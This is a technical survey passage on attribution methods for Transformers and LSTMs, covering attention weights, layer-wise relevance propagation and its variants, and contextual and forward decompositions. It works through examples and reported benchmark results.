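### One layer against four

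Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer is Inherently a Causal Learner*, compared attention in shallow and deep Transformers. They simulated time series of several variables, with known rules for which past values affected each variable. They then trained Transformers with one or four layers to predict the next values and tested whether attention weights could recover these dependencies. For comparison, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

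Attention recovered the dependencies much more accurately in the one-layer models than in the four-layer models, where it revealed little about them. It also agreed better with relevance propagation in the one-layer models. The four-layer models had still learned the dependencies, because relevance propagation recovered them more accurately from four layers than from one when the rules were nonlinear or involved long delays. Wang and colleagues attribute attention's lower accuracy in the deeper models to mixing across layers. Since the two versions had the same vector size and number of heads, comparing them isolates the effect of depth better than comparing an LSTM with BERT.

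The experiment does not measure faithfulness directly, because the correct answer describes how the data arose and not how the model computes its prediction. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues changed each input by one standard deviation, and the effects on the model's predictions correlated strongly with the relevance scores, which makes the comparison more convincing. But four layers are few, simulated time series differ from text in many ways, and the depth comparison for attention appears only in plots and descriptions.

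### Why attention did well in translation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable result for attention. They added attributions from a trained translation model, the teacher, to the attention mechanism of a new student model. If the attributions were informative, the student should translate better. They tested eight methods on translation into English from German, French and Arabic, with 220,000 sentence pairs for each language.

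One teacher, Marian-MT, had six encoder layers, which process the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which produce the translation. The other, mBART, had twelve of each. The table gives the results for German when the student, in its encoder, multiplied its own attention scores by the attributions. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and higher is better. Value Zeroing removes the content that attention takes from a token and measures how much the resulting vectors change.

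| Attribution given to the student | BLEU, Marian-MT teacher | BLEU, mBART teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |

Attention was among the best methods with the six-layer teacher. With the twelve-layer teacher, it fell behind Value Zeroing, and the three other ways of adding it to the student made the German translations slightly worse than those produced without attributions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues observed that mBART's attention gives high values to the last source token. Greater depth could have contributed to the weaker result, but mBART is also multilingual and has a much larger vocabulary. For French, multiplying by attention gave a higher BLEU score with mBART than with Marian-MT, so the results don't consistently decline with depth.

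An attribution can also score well on this test without being faithful to the teacher. The student received attributions for the correct translation even at test time, so the attributions could reveal information about the words it was supposed to produce, which explains how BLEU could rise by 20 points. An attribution that showed which source and target words correspond would help the student even if the teacher had not relied on those correspondences. In a second experiment, attributions that another Transformer could reproduce more accurately were also more useful to the student. Attention maps were the easiest to reproduce, which may give them an advantage regardless of how well they describe the teacher.

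The methods also drew on different parts of the teacher. The attention scores were averages over all layers and heads, while most of the gradient scores came from the first layer. The averages therefore included the early layers, where attention is closest to the words, without tracing the later layers back to the input. The same attributions rarely helped when Nourbakhsh and colleagues added them to the attention between source and translation, and often made the student worse. With the Marian-MT teacher and German text, replacing the student's attention scores there with the teacher's lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 15.7.

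## Layer-wise relevance propagation, from LSTMs to large language models

Attention weights cover only part of what a Transformer computes, and scores like those of rollout do not depend on the output being explained. Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in 2015. LRP starts from the logit of the predicted word or class, treats it as a quantity of *relevance*, and passes it back one layer at a time to the input. Every kind of layer needs a rule for dividing relevance among its inputs, so extending LRP to a new architecture means finding rules for its new operations.

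### The basic rule

Suppose a linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, and output $j$ has relevance $R_j$. The usual rule for text models, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give it, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the output, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged.

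For example, two inputs might add 2 and −1 to a first output, for a total of 1, and 1 each to a second output, for a total of 2. If the outputs have relevances of 3 and 1, the first input receives (2/1) × 3 + (1/2) × 1 = 6.5 and the second receives (−1/1) × 3 + (1/2) × 1 = −2.5. The inputs' relevances sum to 4, as the outputs' do. This property, called *conservation*, amounts to completeness at every layer. It holds exactly only if one also counts the relevance that goes to the biases $b_j$.

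Conservation doesn't limit the size of individual scores. In the example, a relevance of 3 turned into +6 and −3 because the two contributions nearly cancelled. Scores can grow much larger with depth. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) cites earlier proofs that in a network of linear layers, ReLU units and max-pooling, the basic rule without $\epsilon$ gives the same scores as gradient times input. On the ten-layer tent map, LRP would therefore give the input of 0.3 a score of about −307 for an output of 0.8, and the biases would receive the other 308. LRP can improve on gradient times input only if the network has other operations, such as gates, attention and normalization, or if researchers choose a different rule for the linear layers.

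### Gates in an LSTM

An LSTM multiplies signals by gates, and gradient times input credits both factors of a product in full. If a gate of 0.1 multiplies a signal of 2, the result is 0.2, but the gate and the signal each score 0.2, for a total of 0.4. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Arras, Montavon and colleagues gave all the relevance to the signal:

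$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}$$

The rule is based on the idea that the signal carries the content, while the gate only controls how much of it passes. It was tested on a bidirectional LSTM with one hidden layer that sorted film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. LRP identified the important words better than a gradient method did, as judged by the classifier's accuracy when words were deleted in order of their scores.

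This rule can miss part of a word's influence because the network also computes its gates from the words. In "not good", the word "not" might work by closing a gate on the content of "good". The rule would then assign "not" no relevance through that gate, even though "not" reversed the meaning. The test also involved many time steps but only one layer, so it provided no evidence about stacked layers.

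### Normalization in Transformers

One of the first studies to use LRP on a Transformer, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), ranked attention heads and stopped there, without continuing to the input words. Ali, Schnake and colleagues showed in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) why continuing with the existing rules causes trouble. As with BERT's embeddings in the shortcut tests, layer normalization ignores the scale of its input. Differentiating $f(\alpha x) = f(x)$ with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

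$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

Gradient times input through the normalization therefore always sums to zero, whatever the output is.

The input (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the normalized vector is (1, −1). Every pair with the larger number first gives the same result, so the gradient of the first output is zero and neither input gets any credit for the output of 1. Ali and colleagues instead hold the standard deviation fixed at its value for this input. The first output is then half the first input minus half the second, so the contributions are 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1.

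In the extreme case of a vector with only two entries, every gradient vanishes. Llama models use a variant of layer normalization that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. For the input (3, 4), the first output is 0.85. Gradient times input gives scores of +0.54 and −0.54, which cancel, while treating the denominator as a constant gives 0.85 and 0. Models with the Pre-LN arrangement normalize the residual stream just before computing the logits, so gradient times input for that final stream sums to zero even in a one-layer model.

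Fixing the denominator restores the total, but it also determines how credit is divided among the inputs. In the first example, changing the second input from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, although the rule gave that input −0.5. In the second example, changing the input of 4 to 0 raises the output from 0.85 to 1.41, although the rule gave that input 0. The rule therefore satisfies conservation but does not match the effect of removing an input, and only tests on whole models can show how much this matters.

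### Two difficulties in attention

An attention head multiplies attention weights by *values*, the vectors it takes from each position. Both factors depend on the input, as in an LSTM. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that applying the basic rule to each factor separately doubles the total relevance. Without residual connections to carry relevance around the heads, 32 such layers would multiply the total by about 4 billion.

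The second difficulty is the softmax that produces the attention weights. If all the attention scores are zero, the softmax still returns equal positive weights, so no input can be credited for the output. Earlier versions of LRP for Transformers enforced conservation anyway, either by passing relevance straight through the softmax or by dividing the unexplained part equally among the scores. Both methods can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next backward step then divides by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 7B with a question about an article on Mount Everest. Relevances reached magnitudes of about $10^{15}$, compared with at most about 4 under stable rules, and the heat maps looked like random noise.

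Ali and colleagues avoided both difficulties by treating the attention weights as constants too. The attention head is then linear in its values, so the values receive all the relevance. As Arras and colleagues point out, this is the 2017 rule for LSTMs with attention weights in place of gates.

It has the same drawback, since a token receives no relevance for directing attention to another token. Suppose a prompt gives the capitals of France and Italy and ends with "the capital of Italy is". The last mention of "Italy" may matter mainly because it directs attention to "Rome". In the head that does this, "Rome" can receive relevance through its value vector, but "Italy" receives none for that role.

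### The rules of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues aim to assign relevance to the choice of position as well. They approximate each operation with a linear function and attribute to a bias term whatever the approximation doesn't assign to the inputs. The table compares their rules with those of Ali and colleagues, which Achtibat and colleagues call CP-LRP.

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
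| Linear layer | In proportion to contributions | In proportion to contributions |
| Activation function | Passes unchanged | Passes unchanged |
| Attention weights times values | All to the values | Half to the weights, half to the values |
| Softmax in attention | No relevance passes | Gradient times input, the rest to a bias |
| Normalization | Denominator fixed | Denominator fixed |

For a head with outputs $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ the values, the weight $A_{ji}$ receives

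$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\, R_{jp}$$

The rule for the values is the same except that it sums over $j$. The factor of 2 prevents the doubling. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, the averages on which SHAP is based. With zero as the baseline, neither factor has any effect without the other, so each gets half the credit. The same rule applies to Llama's feed-forward blocks, which multiply two transformed copies of their input.

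For the softmax, let $x_i$ be the attention scores, $s_i$ the resulting weights and $R_i$ the relevance of each weight. Then

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j \Big)$$

With scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, the second receives 0, and the bias absorbs 0.76. With scores of 10 and 0, the first score receives only 0.0005. When a head attends almost entirely to one position, the softmax is nearly flat, so almost no relevance reaches the vectors that produced the scores. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this saturation and point out that the values still receive their half of the relevance. In the example of the capitals, "Italy" would receive appreciable relevance for directing attention only if the positions' scores had been fairly close.

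Dividing products equally also makes the scores depend on how a program groups its multiplications. For a product $abc$, multiplying $a$ and $b$ first gives half the relevance to $c$ and a quarter each to $a$ and $b$, while multiplying $b$ and $c$ first gives half to $a$. Both programs always produce the same output, so a score that is supposed to reflect the effect of each input should be the same for both. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about the related problem of relevance scores that differ from the effect of leaving out a single input.

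### Computing the scores

AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a gradient. With gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. Removing tokens one at a time needs one forward pass per token, or 512 passes for a 512-token text.

The original software replaced the backward step of every layer. Arras and colleagues found that it is enough to change a few operations in the forward pass. They replace a product $ab$ with

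$$\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

where the software treats the second term as a constant when it computes derivatives. The value is still $ab$, but the derivatives are half as large, so gradient times input returns half the relevance to each factor. This made AttnLRP 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT-base and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters. The same approach works for MambaLRP, which applies relevance propagation to state-space models, and RelP uses propagation rules to trace contributions between internal components. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the graph of operations that software already builds for computing derivatives, with the aim of supporting any architecture without new code. Wang and colleagues also computed AttnLRP as a modified gradient times input in their 2026 experiments on time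 series, and used the average size of each input's score as a proxy for its expected squared gradient.

AttnLRP is gradient times input on a modified model, so its scores could contain the noise found in the gradients of deep networks. Achtibat and colleagues saw such noise in image Transformers but not in language models, where the scores were sparse. They suggest this may be because text is discrete. They judged the noise by eye, so their faithfulness tests are more informative.

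### Tests on language models

For these tests, Achtibat and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros, once starting with the most relevant tokens and once with the least relevant, and recorded the logit after each step. A faithful ranking should make the logit fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so their measure is the area between the two curves. They applied it to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, using 4,000 film reviews from IMDB and 4,000 Wikipedia texts. For the reviews, they trained only a new final layer.

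Another test measured plausibility on SQuAD by counting how often the highest-scoring token was part of the marked answer when the model had answered correctly. The models were Mixtral 8x7B, whose layers send each token to a few of several feed-forward networks, and Flan-T5-XL, which has an encoder and a decoder.

| Method | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
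| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Gradient times input was barely better than random on Llama, while both versions of LRP did far better, so changing the rules for normalization, gated products and attention made a large difference at 32 layers. AttnLRP scored best in every column, tying on Flan-T5 with gradient-weighted rollout, which also came close on Wikipedia. Most of plain rollout's failure on Wikipedia can therefore be fixed without propagating relevance through the whole model.

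The comparison was less favorable to integrated gradients than it could have been. Achtibat and colleagues tuned SmoothGrad and the rollout methods on part of the data, but ran integrated gradients with its default of 20 steps, the lowest number that Sundararajan and colleagues usually found sufficient. The zero vectors in the test also give every method unfamiliar inputs.

On Mixtral, CP-LRP found the answer in 50 per cent of cases and AttnLRP in 96 per cent, while on Flan-T5 the two LRP versions were only three percentage points apart. Mixtral has 32 layers and Flan-T5-XL has 24 in its encoder and another 24 in its decoder, so the number of layers doesn't explain why CP-LRP did so much worse on Mixtral. Achtibat and colleagues attribute it to operations that Mixtral adds: a softmax that chooses among the feed-forward networks, and products within those networks. This explanation is plausible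 because CP-LRP has no suitable rules for these products, but the two models also differ in their training and in the form of their answers.

Achtibat and colleagues also intervened on single neurons. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", AttnLRP assigned high relevance to a neuron in layer 17 of Phi-1.5 for the prediction "Arctic". The texts that activated this neuron most were about cold. When the researchers switched it off and amplified a neuron that AttnLRP had associated with sweets, the model continued a similar prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the neurons affect the output, but it is weak evidence that the first neuron's relevance score was accurate, because the edit combined two changes, one of them a strong amplification.

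### Relevance for positions

A Transformer also needs information about the order of its tokens. BERT adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Llama instead rotates the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights, in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing LRP methods ignore this positional information and therefore lose part of the relevance they propagate.

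The argument is simple when a model adds word and position vectors. The basic rule divides the relevance of the sum between them, so reporting only the word's share breaks conservation. In three image Transformers, the share of the positions was between 9 and 22 per cent. For rotations, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation matrix in each layer as a separate input. In layer $k$, the matrix for position $i$ receives

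$$R(\text{rotation}_{i,k}) = \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde Q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2} R(\tilde K_i)$$

where $\tilde Q_i$ and $\tilde K_i$ are the rotated query and key. A token's final score adds the positive parts of these relevances over all layers to the positive part of the word's own AttnLRP relevance. Collecting relevance layer by layer is meant to stop negative contributions in some layers from cancelling positive ones in others.

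The tests used Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning and models fine-tuned on film reviews. The table shows one of the measures, which adds tokens in order of relevance and records how strongly they activate the output (higher is better).

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positional relevance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
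| Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The improvements are small on this measure and somewhat larger on the squared error in the output, which fell by 14.5 per cent for Llama 2 and by about 3 per cent for next-word prediction. On TinyLlama, one of the two error scores fell by 39 per cent and the other rose slightly.

Positional relevance alone does about as well as AttnLRP, which is surprising because a position by itself doesn't indicate whether its word matters. The formula may explain this, since the relevance of a rotation comes from the relevance of the query and key at that position, and both depend on the word. What Bakish and colleagues call positional relevance may therefore be largely relevance from the attention mechanism, collected from all layers before it can cancel. Their ablation is consistent with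 this. When they didn't collect positive relevance separately in each layer, the score for Llama 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The gain thus seems to depend at least as much on how the method adds up relevance across layers as on including positions.

Bakish and colleagues also give an example in which standard LRP assigns zero to every token. In their two-token model, the words have no effect on the queries, keys or values, so only positions determine the output. They call the zero scores unfaithful, but zero is correct as a measure of how much the model relied on each word, because replacing either word would leave the output unchanged. Positional scores instead measure the influence of the input's structure. Keeping only positive parts also means that the final scores no longer sum to the output, even if each propagation step conserves relevance.

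### When later layers stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that the scores from several versions of LRP hardly depend on the network's last layers. Since those layers produce the final prediction, such scores can't explain it faithfully.

The objection applies to rules that pass back only positive contributions. The best known is the $z^+$ rule, which developers of image methods adopted partly because the basic rule gives noisy results. It replaces every negative $a_i w_{ij}$ with zero before computing the shares. Each backward step then multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of more and more such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

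$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots \to c\,\gamma^T, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (c\,\gamma^T)\,v = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

The vector $v$ is the relevance that arrives from the later layers. It affects the result only through the number $\gamma^T v$, which scales the fixed vector $c$. The relative scores of the input are therefore the same for every output.

Two matrices that both conserve the total relevance illustrate the difference between positive and signed rules:

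$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the explanation of one class starts with relevances (1, 0) and the explanation of another starts with (0, 1). After one step with $P$, they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After six steps, they are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.571, 0.429), so the two classes have almost the same explanation. Attention rollout also multiplies matrices without negative entries, so it loses the differences between positions in the same way. With $S$, both vectors return to their starting values every two steps, so after six steps they are (1, 0) and (0, 1) again. Explanations can still converge when the matrices have negative entries, but convergence is no longer guaranteed.

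Sixt and colleagues tested only image networks: a six-layer network for small images, and the much deeper VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced the relevances at a late layer with two random vectors, propagated both back and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For almost all the modified rules, the similarity rose to at least 0.99. The $z^+$ rule exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network, so this failure doesn't require great depth. The skip connections in ResNet-50 didn't prevent it.

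The failure is easy to miss because most images in the standard datasets show only one kind of object. On a picture containing both a cat and a dog, the $z^+$ rule produced nearly identical maps for the two classes. The basic rule did not converge, because it amounts to gradient times input in these networks. Neither did DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those on a baseline and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

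The theorem doesn't cover AttnLRP as Achtibat and colleagues use it on language models, because they apply the basic rule to every linear layer and so keep the negative contributions. The softmax rule can also return negative relevance. The 2017 method for LSTMs used the basic rule too. The objection is more relevant to the version of LRP for translation models that Voita, Sennrich and Titov published in 2021, because it used the $z^+$ rule for the products in attention.

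For image Transformers, AttnLRP uses a rule that gives extra weight, $\gamma$, to positive contributions. If two inputs add 3 and −2 to an output of 1, the basic rule divides a relevance of 1 into 3 and −2. With $\gamma = 1$, the shares become 1.5 and −0.5, and as $\gamma$ grows they approach 1 and 0, the shares under the $z^+$ rule. In CP-LRP, switching to this weighted rule raised the faithfulness score on an image Transformer from 2.53 to 6.06. The weighted rule reduces noise by moving toward the $z^+$ rule, which loses information from later layers. Achtibat and colleagues say that $\gamma$ needs tuning for each model and dataset.

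The theorem doesn't apply to AttnLRP, but that doesn't show that the method's scores on a language model are sensitive to the model's later layers. The token-replacement test can't settle this, since a method could do well by finding tokens that affect many possible outputs. A more direct check would be to send random relevance vectors back through a deep language model, as Sixt and colleagues did with image networks. The results would still need careful interpretation, because many late layers in large models add little to the residual stream, so most relevance should bypass them even under a faithful rule.

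## Contextual decomposition and other forward decompositions

*Forward decompositions* split the input into parts, such as one phrase and everything else, and follow each part through the layers to the logit, whereas relevance propagation works backward from the output. At every layer the parts add up to what the model computed, so completeness holds throughout. Nonlinear steps are difficult because the parts interact there, and the method needs a rule for assigning credit among them.

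### Contextual decomposition in an LSTM

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced the approach for LSTMs under the name *contextual decomposition*. For a chosen phrase, they write every hidden state as a sum:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The vector $\beta_t$ contains what comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ contains everything that involves other words. After the last word, the network multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix $W$ to get the logits, so the phrase's score is $W\beta_T$.

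Linear steps treat the two parts separately, but an activation function such as tanh doesn't. Murdoch and colleagues therefore measure how much each part changes the result when it comes first and when it comes second, and take the average:

$$L(\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta + \gamma) - \tanh(\gamma)\big]$$

Suppose the phrase and the remainder both equal 1. The phrase raises the output by 0.762 if it comes first (from 0 to 0.762) and by 0.202 if it comes second (from 0.762 to 0.964). The rule assigns it the average, 0.482. The remainder also receives 0.482, and the two sum to tanh(2), or 0.964. Without an interaction, the parts would have produced 1.523 together. The interaction is therefore −0.559, and the rule assigns half of it to each part.

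Products of gates and content follow a different rule. The phrase gets only the product of its own contributions, and the remainder gets every other term, including those that involve both the phrase and the other words. If the phrase contributes 0.3 to a gate and 0.4 to the content, and the other words contribute 0.5 and 0.2, the full product is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The phrase gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the remainder gets 0.36. Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate because doing so did not improve their results.

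### One sum, many divisions

Other rules would also give an exact sum. The phrase could always come first, so that it receives tanh(β) and the remainder receives the rest, or it could always come last. The table applies each rule repeatedly to the example above, as if the network were a stack of tanh layers with nothing between them.

| Layers | Output | Phrase's share, averaged | Phrase's share, always first | Phrase's share, always last |
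|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 50% | 79% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.468 | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 12 | 0.341 | 50% | 97% | 3% |

The rules assign the phrase different amounts of credit after one layer, and after twelve they differ on whether it mattered at all, although the two parts started out equal and all three columns describe the same computation. Residual connections would reduce this effect in a Transformer, because they pass the parts on unchanged, so that only what each layer adds has to be divided. But a completeness check can't detect the problem at any depth. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which uses contextual decomposition to measure how strongly words interact, says that its measure misses errors from the way credit is divided between a phrase and its interactions.

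Good results on sentiment support the averaging rule. Existing methods scored "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" as neutral or very negative, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then looked for film reviews containing a phrase, between one third and two thirds of the review's length, with the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leaving the phrase out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

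Contextual decomposition had a smaller advantage for single words. On the film reviews, its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the weights of a simple linear classifier, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients. On Yelp reviews, an older decomposition did slightly better than contextual decomposition (0.56 against 0.52). All of these tests measure plausibility, since they rely on the assumption that the LSTM processes phrases as the annotators or a linear classifier would.

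Phrase scores can also isolate interactions between words. Subtracting the scores of "not" and "good" from the score of "not good" gives what the combination adds. In Murdoch and colleagues' test, these differences clearly separated negated praise from negated criticism. The LSTM rule in relevance propagation can miss such interactions because it assigns no relevance to gates.

### Deeper networks and BERT

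When Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to image networks, a direct extension of the LSTM rules did not perform well on the deeper networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They made two changes. They divided each layer's bias between the parts in proportion to the size of their contributions, and they replaced averaging with the rule that the phrase (here a patch of the image) always comes first:

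$$\beta' = \text{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \text{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\beta)$$

If the patch contributes 2 to a unit and the rest of the image contributes −3, the unit is off and outputs 0. The new rule still passes on 2 for the patch and −2 for the rest, whereas averaging would have passed on 1 and −1. The new rule keeps the patch's full signal even where the rest of the image has cancelled it, so later layers process a signal that is absent from the unit's actual output.

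This is fairly direct evidence that rules for a shallow model can fail in a deeper one. But the ImageNet networks also processed larger and more varied images, so depth may not be the only cause.

Singh and colleagues used the scores to build a tree of phrases or patches, starting with single features and joining neighbours that interact strongly. They showed the trees to eleven graduate students, who had to pick the more accurate of two networks. For VGG-16, the ImageNet network, the students did better than chance only with this method, but its lead over the others was statistically weak (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). The experiment is a weak test of faithfulness because the students were judging which explanation looked more sensible.

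Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, objected that a phrase's score still depends on the words around it. In the tanh example, a phrase that contributes 1 receives 0.762 if the remainder is 0, 0.482 if the remainder is 1 and 0.383 if it is 3. Singh's rule for activations avoids this dependence, but dividing the bias reintroduces it. Jin and colleagues wanted to measure what combining two phrases adds, so they needed a value for each phrase on its own.

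They replaced the real neighbouring words with samples from a small language model and averaged over the resulting activations:

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\big]$$

where $h$ is the input to the activation function $\sigma$ in each sampled context. This amounts to letting the phrase always come last, averaged over many contexts. Whether it is an improvement depends on the question. An average over contexts suits somebody who wants to know what "very" generally does in a classifier. For one particular prediction, the actual context is part of what the model computed, and a score that ignores it could be less faithful.

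BERT uses two operations that the earlier rules did not cover, softmax and layer normalization. Jin and colleagues did not decompose softmax. When the phrase was short, they also left the denominator of layer normalization whole, assuming that a few words hardly affect it, and found that this improved performance. They reported that their method beat earlier hierarchical explanations for both LSTMs and BERT, on sentiment analysis and on identifying relations between entities, in automatic tests and human judgements. Their simpler method, which samples the neighbouring words, masks the phrase and records the change in the output, also beat the earlier explanations. Since it needs no rules for individual layers, its success suggests that much of the gain came from sampling rather than decomposition.

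*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu et al., 2024) adapts contextual decomposition to Transformers under the name CD-T. CD-T is meant to find circuits, small sets of internal components that together carry out a task, rather than to score words. Searching for circuits would have made little sense for a one-layer LSTM.

### One vector for each token

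For a whole prompt, following all the tokens at once is more useful than following one phrase and a remainder. DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023) propagates a separate vector for each input token through the layers. Unlike the nonnegative scores of the earlier GlobEnc, these vectors can cancel one another in a later layer, as they do in the model.

Most of a Transformer is easy to decompose in this way if one treats the attention weights and the denominator in layer normalization as constants, as the relevance propagation method CP-LRP does. Only the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks still need a rule, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle these functions.

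ALTI-Logit, by Ferrando and colleagues (2023), stops at that point. The final residual stream is the sum of everything the layers have added to it, so the method can calculate how much each attention block and each feed-forward block contributed to the logit. It divides the attention blocks' contributions among the positions they attended to, and then traces these positions back to the input with ALTI's layer-by-layer scores. It doesn't trace the feed-forward contributions any further. In the notation of Arras and colleagues, leaving out biases,

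$$\text{logit} = \sum_t R_t + \sum_l \tilde R_l$$

where $R_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $\tilde R_l$ is the contribution of the feed-forward block in layer $l$ at the position of the prediction. If the attention blocks supply 3 of a logit of 10, the words share only that 3. The remaining 7 belongs to the feed-forward blocks, even though these blocks could only respond to what the words had put into the stream.

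The tracing step also inherits some of rollout's convergence with depth. With the two-token matrix from the discussion of rollout, it would assign to the first token 67 per cent of a contribution that the thirteenth layer takes from position 1, and 66 per cent of one taken from position 2. Contributions from early layers pass through fewer multiplications and stay distinct. ALTI-Logit is therefore less affected by this convergence than rollout is, and the difference depends on which layers supply most of the logit.

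The method needs only two forward passes. It was designed for Pre-LN models, and Ferrando and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, where it did better than gradients, integrated gradients, rollout and GlobEnc.

### DePass

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, continue through the feed-forward blocks. They fix the attention weights, the normalization and the activation of every neuron, and then divide each neuron's output among the tokens. Let $a_m$ be what token $m$'s part contributes to the neuron's input. The token's share is

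$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}$$

The shares are positive and add up to one, so no score can become extremely large when large contributions nearly cancel. If two tokens contribute 2 and −1, a proportional rule would give them 200 and −100 per cent of the neuron's output, while this rule gives them 95 and 5 per cent. However, the second token then gets positive credit for an activation it reduced.

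Tokens that contribute nothing also get a share, because the exponential of zero is one. In a prompt of 100 tokens where one contributes 2 to a neuron and the other 99 contribute nothing, the contributing token receives 7 per cent of the credit and the rest share 93 per cent. If it contributes 10, it receives 99.6 per cent. The rule is therefore reasonable for strongly driven neurons but spreads credit widely for others, especially in longer prompts. As written, the formula also credits tokens that come after the position in question and can't have influenced it, unless the software excludes them.

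The division also depends on how one splits the text. For the start of a sentence about Catalonia, the name's two tokens score 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43. When Hong and colleagues treat the name as one word from the beginning, it scores 6.38. For "Darrieux", the token scores total 6.05, while the whole word scores 4.12. Every other step in DePass is additive, so a proportional rule would not produce these differences.

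Hong and colleagues accept that the rule is a heuristic and defend it by its results. On factual prompts for Llama 2 7B, masking the 10 per cent of tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the right answer by 81 per cent. The reduction was 59 per cent with a proportional rule and 65 per cent with a rule that shifts the contributions to make them nonnegative. The choice of rule therefore makes a large practical difference in a 32-layer model, although the contributions add up exactly to the same total under all three rules.

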